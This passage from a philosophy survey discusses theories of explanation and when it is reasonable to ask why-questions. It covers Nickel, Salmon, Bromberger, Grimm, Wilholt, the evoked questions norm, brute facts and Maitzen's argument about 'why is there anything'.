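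On this view the shadow cannot explain the tower's height because the tower blocks the light and the shadow has no effect on the tower. Salmon does not claim that all explanations are causal. He grants that a theory that unifies many regularities gives us another kind of understanding, and he counts Fermat's principle as an example.

### Must one theory cover every why-question?

If causes make an answer relevant in physics and something else does in mathematics, perhaps we should not expect a single theory of relevance. Nickel (2010), in *How General Do Theories of Explanation Have to Be?*, calls this view *moderation*. He distinguishes it from *scepticism*, the view he attributes to van Fraassen, that no information is distinctively explanatory. Nickel rejects both views, but he thinks a sceptic can resist Kitcher and Salmon's argument. Their objection that any truth could explain any other,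 he argues, only restates the sceptic's position. The sceptic can also reply that even if we would never accept "Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 because he was born under a Gemini sun", a sentence can sound wrong in every context for reasons other than falsity.

Nickel therefore looks for evidence about truth. Compare two claims about the moon:

- The moon appears there because it was at a certain place earlier.
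- The moon appears there because it will be at a certain place later.

We reject the claim about the moon's later position and readily accept its negation. If the claim were true but odd, its negation would be false. Nickel concludes that the claim is false.

A sceptic can agree and say that it is false only because of the R we have in mind. Nickel replies by adapting van Fraassen's example of the warped conductor, putting the conductor on a space probe. "Because a strong current went through it" is the better answer in some contexts, and "because it was in the Earth's magnetic field" in others. Van Fraassen would say that R differs between these contexts. But we can also join the two answers with "and" in a single sentence that sounds true.

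Perhaps the context shifts halfway through that sentence. Nickel replies that listeners can normally refuse such a shift. If someone says that Adam ate the apple because Eve offered it to him, we can object, "That's not true. He might have juggled it", to insist on a different contrast. It would be strange to make the same kind of objection in the conductor case by saying that the conductor warped only because of the current. So Nickel thinks both answers are true in both contexts, and that once the contrast is fixed, R does not vary.

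Nickel then applies the same test across subjects. A calculator shows "4" after someone enters "2 + 2 =" because of its wiring, and also because 2 + 2 = 4. Sue knocked on the door because she wanted to go in, and also because it would have been rude not to. The answers in each pair address the same contrast, and we can join them with "and". Nickel infers that a single relevance relation covers natural science, mathematics and ethics. Since arithmetic causes nothing, that relation cannot be causation, and he concludes that causal theories of explanation fail.

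The test with "and" is ingenious, but it shows less than Nickel wants. Two answers can both be true because R covers several kinds of reason, as Skow's "cause or ground" does. Skow could also say that the arithmetic is a reason why the wiring makes the calculator show "4", not a reason why the calculator shows "4". And if Sue didn't know that walking in without knocking would be rude, "because it would have been rude not to" no longer sounds true, which suggests that her awareness of the rule made her knock.

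Nickel raises a problem for anyone who simply lists kinds of relevance, since "because" joins them so easily. What they share may be dependence. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* takes "because" to communicate a relation of dependence, which is typically but not always causal, and leaves the rest to conversation. Dependence also has a direction, since the shadow depends on the tower but not vice versa. But we would still need an account of dependence.

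### Verdicts on the tower

| Account | Does the shadow's length explain the tower's height? | What the account must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Hempel | Yes, because the deduction is valid and uses a law | Feeling that one direction is wrong is no evidence against an explanation |
| Bromberger | No | Some abnormic law covers the heights of towers in general, and rewritten laws like Teller's do not count |
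| Kitcher | No | The patterns that unify our knowledge best never run backwards |
| Khalifa and colleagues | No | We can tell what to hold fixed when we suppose that a competitor's premises are false |
| Van Fraassen | In some contexts | Something other than the asker's interests excludes contrived relations |
| Skow and Salmon | No | Causes have a direction that does not depend on who is asking |

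The equation that links the tower and its shadow is the same in both directions, so the formal accounts (the first four in the table) all have to find the difference in other laws, other arguments or other suppositions. Each account works only if these show that the tower explains the shadow and not the reverse, and Barnes's particles and the billiard balls suggest that they do not always give the right direction of explanation.

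The causal account is the simplest one that reaches the verdict most people share. But it makes the substantial assumption that causation has a direction. Newton's laws allow calculation in both directions, so a causal theorist must find the direction of causation elsewhere, and an empiricist may refuse to believe in it at all. The account also needs a supplement for cases like the temperatures on the equator.

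Context still matters to the question about the tower, in the way Lloyd and Anderson describe. Someone who asks why the tower is so high may want to know what the Chevalier had in mind or how the workmen built it. Both affected its height, and the asker's interest determines which to mention.

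## When is it reasonable to ask why?

Someone who asks why a tower is so high assumes that there is a reason. That assumption is safe for towers, but less safe for the exact moment a uranium atom decays or for the existence of the universe. Philosophers disagree about whether we should ask why in such cases, and about what makes people want an explanation.

### Bromberger's two predicaments

Bromberger's "An Approach to Explanation" (1965) describes two ways of being at a loss for an answer. A person is in a *p-predicament* about a question if they believe it has a correct answer but can think of none that is consistent with what they know or believe. They are in a *b-predicament* if the question does have a correct answer but they cannot think of it.

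Ordinary ignorance is milder than either predicament. In *On Knowing What One Does Not Know*, Wilholt (2020) admits that he does not know the distance between Calgary and Miami. He could presumably name plenty of distances that might be right, so he is in neither predicament. He also does not know why ice stays slippery far below its melting point, even under someone standing still. A person standing still produces no heat by friction, which rules out the obvious answer that friction melts the surface. Someone who knows this and can think of no other answer is in a p-predicament.

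A person can be in one predicament without the other, because a p-predicament depends on what the person believes, whereas a b-predicament also depends on whether there is a correct answer. Doctors who blamed malaria on bad air saw no objection to their answer, so they were not in a p-predicament. They were still in a b-predicament, because they could not have thought of the correct answer, a parasite carried by mosquitoes. Someone else may be sure that there is a reason why a uranium atom decayed at noon rather than at one o'clock. If there is no such reason, this person is in a p-predicament but not in a b-predicament.

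Bromberger used the two states to say what explanations are for. We tell a visitor the time, but we *explain* why ice is slippery, because people may be unable to think of an acceptable answer to the second question.

That is too strong as a general claim, though it fits the most impressive explanations. In Wiśniewski's example, someone asking why *château* adds *x* in the plural starts with three possible answers and no objection to any of them. The inquirer is in neither predicament, yet "because it ends in *-au*, and is not an exception" still explains the plural. Bromberger could reply that people who don't know the list of exceptions might be in a predicament about the same question. But then the predicaments no longer explain why a particular person asks.

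### Rules, surprise and alternatives

Grimm (2008) similarly complains in *Explanatory Inquiry and the Need for Explanation* that the notion of a p-predicament describes a puzzled person's state but not what made the question puzzling.

Bromberger's 1966 theory suggests an answer. On that view, a why-question arises when someone sees its topic as a departure from a general rule, such as "No gas expands". Bromberger denied that the topic must therefore be surprising. The general rule is false, and the asker may know this. A French teacher who has written *chevaux* thousands of times is not surprised by it, but can still ask why it departs from the rule that nouns add *s* in the plural.

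Other philosophers, including Charles Peirce and Hempel, have linked the need for explanation to surprise. Grimm's counterexample is a bicycle wheel that squeaks every day. The rider fully expects the squeak and still wants to know why it happens. The squeak may have surprised the rider at first, but people can also ask why about things that never surprised them. For example, a person who has only ever seen green leaves might see them turn gold in autumn and ask the following summer why leaves are green.

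Grimm thinks that a fact seems to need explaining when we sense that things might have been otherwise. We are puzzled that A is F because we think A might have been G, and we want to know what the difference depends on. For example, the tau, a heavy relative of the electron, has about 3,500 times the electron's mass. We know that other elementary particles have other masses, so it seems that the tau could have had a different mass too. Grimm argues that a ratio of exactly three would have been just as puzzling, even though it looks less arbitrary.

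Bromberger's account has more trouble with the tau, because there is no familiar rule for what its mass should be. We could make one up, such as "No particle has 3,500 times the mass of an electron". But we could do that for almost any topic, so the existence of a rule would not separate the facts that puzzle us from those that don't.

The alternatives that matter are usually only some of the logically possible ones. If the corn in a field grows to between 6 and 8 feet, we might wonder why one stalk is 7 feet high rather than 8, but not why it isn't 7,000 feet high. Our beliefs about what things can do determine which alternatives we take seriously. When a brick shatters a window, someone with no experience of the world might ask why the window did not turn into a frog. Most people would reject the question by replying that windows can't do that, but someone who believes in magic might answer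 that the brick had newt's oil on it.

Grimm adds that a sense of alternatives is not enough to make someone curious about why something happened. A physicist can believe that a radon atom might have decayed a little earlier and feel no curiosity about why it didn't, because she thinks the timing was a matter of chance and nothing made the difference. To be curious, a person must also suppose that something accounts for the difference, which is close to Bromberger's requirement that someone in a p-predicament take the question to have a correct answer.

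### What prompts people to ask

Surprise may still be a common reason for asking why. In 1981 the psychologists Paul Wong and Bernard Weiner reported five experiments in which people said what questions they would ask themselves after events such as passing or failing an exam. People were most likely to look for causes when the result was both bad and unexpected. Unexpected events also hold infants' attention. In a study that Grimm cites, four-month-olds looked reliably longer at a block that stayed in mid-air after someone released it, held up by a hidden support, than at blocks that fell. This shows that infants notice when an object breaks a familiar pattern, but not that they want a reason.

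Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people explain an event by selecting a condition that is abnormal given their background knowledge. For example, when a train derails at a faulty rail, people explain the accident by the faulty rail. The train's speed and weight also contributed, but trains that arrive safely have those too.

Hilton and Slugoski's experiments used routine events, such as a customer buying something at a supermarket. People already assume that almost everyone buys something there, so they learn nothing from being told. Hilton and Slugoski found that such background knowledge affects which causes people pick. An abnormal condition in their sense closely resembles the condition after "unless" in one of Bromberger's laws. But the researchers chose the events that participants explained, so the experiments are more relevant to how people answer why-questions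 than to when they ask them.

In three studies with a total of 867 participants, published in 2020, Emily Liquin and Tania Lombrozo measured people's curiosity about the answers to why-questions and looked for judgements that predicted it. The best predictors were how much people expected to learn from the answer and how useful they expected it to be. Novelty, surprise and the sense of a gap in one's knowledge also predicted curiosity, but they did not account for the effects of expected learning and usefulness.

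These results count against the view that surprise is all that matters. They also point to a factor that Bromberger and Grimm leave out, which is whether a person expects to learn something worth knowing from the explanation. Someone can see that a fact departs from a rule, or might have been otherwise, without expecting this. Grimm does distinguish practical from intellectual needs for explanation. He wants to know why his own roof leaks and may not care why yours does. But the expectation of learning something is at least partly intellectual.

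### Knowing that there is an answer

A person can be curious about a question that has no answer. Wilholt uses Bromberger's work to define *conscious ignorance*, the kind that can guide research. A person is consciously ignorant about a question if all of these conditions hold:

1. She understands the question and is aware of it.
2. She does not know a correct answer.
3. The question has a correct answer.
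4. She believes that she does not know a correct answer.
5. She believes that the question has one.

Columbus failed condition 4 because he thought he knew the distance from the Canary Islands to Japan, though he was wrong by a factor of almost five. Newton failed condition 5 for the question of how light waves are propagated, because he thought it had no correct answer. Condition 3 excludes the question of why yellow bile causes warm diseases while phlegm causes cold ones. Being unable to answer that question isn't ignorance, because it has no correct answer.

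According to condition 3, people who don't know whether a question has an answer also don't know whether they are ignorant about it. Bromberger came to think that we are often in this position with why-questions. Cox reports that Bromberger later argued that we may be unable to know what the possible answers to a why-question are, or even whether it has an answer.

Anyone who knows that a pole is a solid object knows that "What is the height of the pole?" has a true answer, and that the answer is a length. But someone can know that the pole is 40 feet high without knowing whether there is a reason why it is. We believe there is one because we know how poles come to be where they are, not because of anything in the question "Why is the pole 40 feet high?"

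Cox thinks philosophers have supported this conclusion by claiming that "why" has an exceptional grammar, a claim he rejects. But the conclusion does not depend on that claim. If "why" just means "for which reason", we still have to find out whether there is a reason. The same problem can arise with "From which shop did she buy that coat?", because she may have made the coat herself. We can find that out by asking her. It is much harder to find out that a fact has no explanation, since failing to find one may only mean that we haven't thought of it.

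### The evoked questions norm

Philosophers have long criticised some questions by saying that they "do not arise". P. F. Strawson and Peter Geach had in mind questions about things that don't exist, such as "Is phlogiston dangerous?" Willard-Kyle, Millson and Whitcomb, in *Evoked Questions and Inquiring Attitudes*, turn this criticism into a rule about wondering, curiosity and similar attitudes. They base it on the relation of evocation from Wiśniewski's logic. Rationality requires that you wonder about a question only if

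1. your background information establishes that at least one of its direct answers is true, and
2. the same information supplies none of those answers.

They call the first condition soundness and the second openness. In the version they prefer, your background information is what you know, and it "establishes" or "supplies" whatever it entails. They also allow weaker readings, in which background information might be what you reasonably believe, and "establishes" might mean "makes probable". A question can meet both conditions and still not be worth wondering about.

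The norm accounts for several kinds of bad question:

| Kind of question | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | How was your burger, and why haven't you eaten anything? | You can't know that both questions have true answers |
| Neglectful | Will Willow read *Frankenstein* or *Ulysses*? (She may choose *Beloved*.) | You don't know that the question has a true answer |
| Moore-paradoxical | Why has the train left without my knowing that it has left? | You can't know what the question presupposes |
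| "Duh" | Where is my wallet? (You know it is in your pocket or on the nightstand, and not in your pocket.) | Your knowledge entails the answer |
| Self-answering | Have the daffodils bloomed, and why did they bloom early? | The second question presupposes an answer to the first |
| Epistemically incoherent | Who stole the tarts, and how come I know who did? | The second question presupposes that you can answer the first |

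The daffodil and tart cases are the most interesting because each pair of questions can meet either condition but not both. Willard-Kyle and colleagues take this as evidence that the conditions belong in a single norm. They concede that the train example requires a further principle about what people can know by inference, and that a weak version of it covers only some cases.

The version that Willard-Kyle and colleagues prefer has the less welcome result that it is irrational to wonder whether a difficult theorem is true. Anything a person knows entails every logical truth, so the question is never open. They accept this as a fact about ideal rationality and don't think a mathematician should be blamed for wondering. They compare it with the view that ideally rational people are certain of all logical truths. Anyone who dislikes the result can adopt one of the weaker versions.

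They also argue that several fields converge on the norm. One is inquisitive epistemic logic, which extends the inquisitive model of questions to what people know and wonder. The agents in its models wonder only about questions that meet both conditions, but this gives the norm less support than it seems to, because the agents meet the conditions by design. The definition of "wonders" rules out questions whose answers an agent knows, and a separate requirement guarantees that the agent's questions have true answers. The table of bad questions is better support for the norm.

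For why-questions, the second condition gives different results on different theories of direct answers. A doctor who treated John before anyone had connected paresis with syphilis might know that John has paresis, that Bill and Sarah do not, and that only John had untreated syphilis. On van Fraassen's definition, "because" adds no more to the truth conditions of an answer than "and" would. Her knowledge therefore entails a direct answer, provided that the syphilis bears the relevance relation to the topic, and the norm forbids her to wonder why John has paresis, though she plainly should. Skow's account gives a better result. On it, an answer states that the syphilis is a *reason why* John has paresis, and nothing the doctor knows entails this.

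### Brute facts

A *brute fact* is a fact that has no explanation. The difficult case for the norm is someone who knows that P is true but not whether P is brute.

With most everyday questions, by contrast, the asker knows that there is an answer. The guest who finds a melted teaspoon in the punch knows from experience that spoons don't melt for no reason. That satisfies the first condition, even if the guest cannot think of any possible answer. The norm therefore allows people in p-predicaments to wonder, as long as they *know*, rather than merely believe, that there is an answer.

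A physicist might know the mass of the tau but have no idea whether anything explains it. String theorists hope to explain the masses of particles by how tiny strings vibrate. As Grimm notes, we could then ask why some strings vibrate differently from others. The series of questions may end in a brute fact, and the physicist does not know where. If she wonders why the tau has its mass, she violates the preferred version of the norm, yet this seems a perfectly good question for a physicist to ask herself.

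A weaker reading requires only that the physicist's information make it probable that there is an answer. This avoids the result if she thinks an explanation is likely. But even if she thinks the chance is only one in five, her curiosity still seems reasonable, because finding an explanation would be so valuable.

Willard-Kyle and colleagues do not discuss brute facts, but their treatment of neglectful questions suggests a better reply. If Willow may choose any of three books, someone wondering which of two she will read should add the third to the question. Similarly, the physicist can wonder whether there is a reason for the tau's mass and, if so, what it is. This question has a true answer whether or not there is a reason, and she can investigate it by looking for an explanation in the usual way.

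Many scientists probably have the longer question in mind when they ask why. It makes the norm less restrictive than it first appeared, since anyone unsure whether P has an explanation can comply by adding "if there is a reason". People then violate the norm only if they assume there is a reason without knowing that there is one.

Van Fraassen's rule gets the same result without rewording the question. Under this rule, a why-question can arise for the physicist as long as nothing she accepts rules out a reason of the kind she wants. Van Fraassen agrees with Willard-Kyle and colleagues that someone who is convinced that the time of a radioactive decay is pure chance should not wonder why the atom decayed when it did. They disagree only about people who are undecided, and van Fraassen's rule is closer to how those people ordinarily use the word "why".

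### "Why is there anything?"

Leibniz called the question of why there is something rather than nothing "the first question that should rightly be asked". Maitzen (2011), in *Stop Asking Why There's Anything*, argues that it is not a proper question. He is replying to theists who say that science can explain penguins and cancer but not why anything exists. By "anything" they mean things in space and time that might not have existed, which excludes numbers, for instance.

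Maitzen asks us to hold a capped ballpoint pen and say how many *things* are in our hand. We can't, because we don't know whether to count the cap, the ink cartridge, each centimetre of the barrel or every electron. But we can say how many *pens* we are holding, because "pen" comes with a standard for what counts as one pen and for when it is still the same pen, which "thing" lacks. Philosophers call "thing" a *dummy sortal*, meaning a word that behaves grammatically like the name of a kind but doesn't pick one out.

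Maitzen thinks "Why is there anything?" has this defect too. We can offer to explain why there are pens or penguins, but if the questioner replies each time that this is not what they meant, they have not told us what they want explained. Once they name a real kind of thing, science can in principle answer.

The point about counting seems right, but it doesn't show that the question is empty. We can know that a hand holds something without knowing how many things it holds. "There is at least one thing" follows from "There is at least one pen", so it is true, and a true statement can be the topic of a why-question. Someone could also avoid the word "thing" and ask why it is not the case that there are no pens, no penguins, no electrons and so on for every kind.

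Maitzen could answer that explaining the pens, the penguins and the rest would then explain everything. In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes says much the same about twenty particles of matter: if we know the cause of each, it is unreasonable to ask for the cause of all twenty. Demea still wants to know why there has been this succession of causes rather than none. His request seems intelligible, because we explain penguins by their ancestors and pens by factories, which might not have existed either.

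The question "Why is there something?" fits badly into some accounts of when why-questions arise. Bromberger's theory requires a topic that says something about a particular individual, and "There is something" does not. Grimm looks for a subject that might have been different, and it is hard to say what that subject would be here, unless it is the world as a whole.

Under the evoked questions norm, what the asker knows matters more. Leibniz, who asked why there is something rather than nothing, held that every truth has a sufficient reason. If he knew this, he knew that his question had an answer and could reasonably wonder what it was. People who doubt his principle can still wonder whether there is a reason why anything exists.
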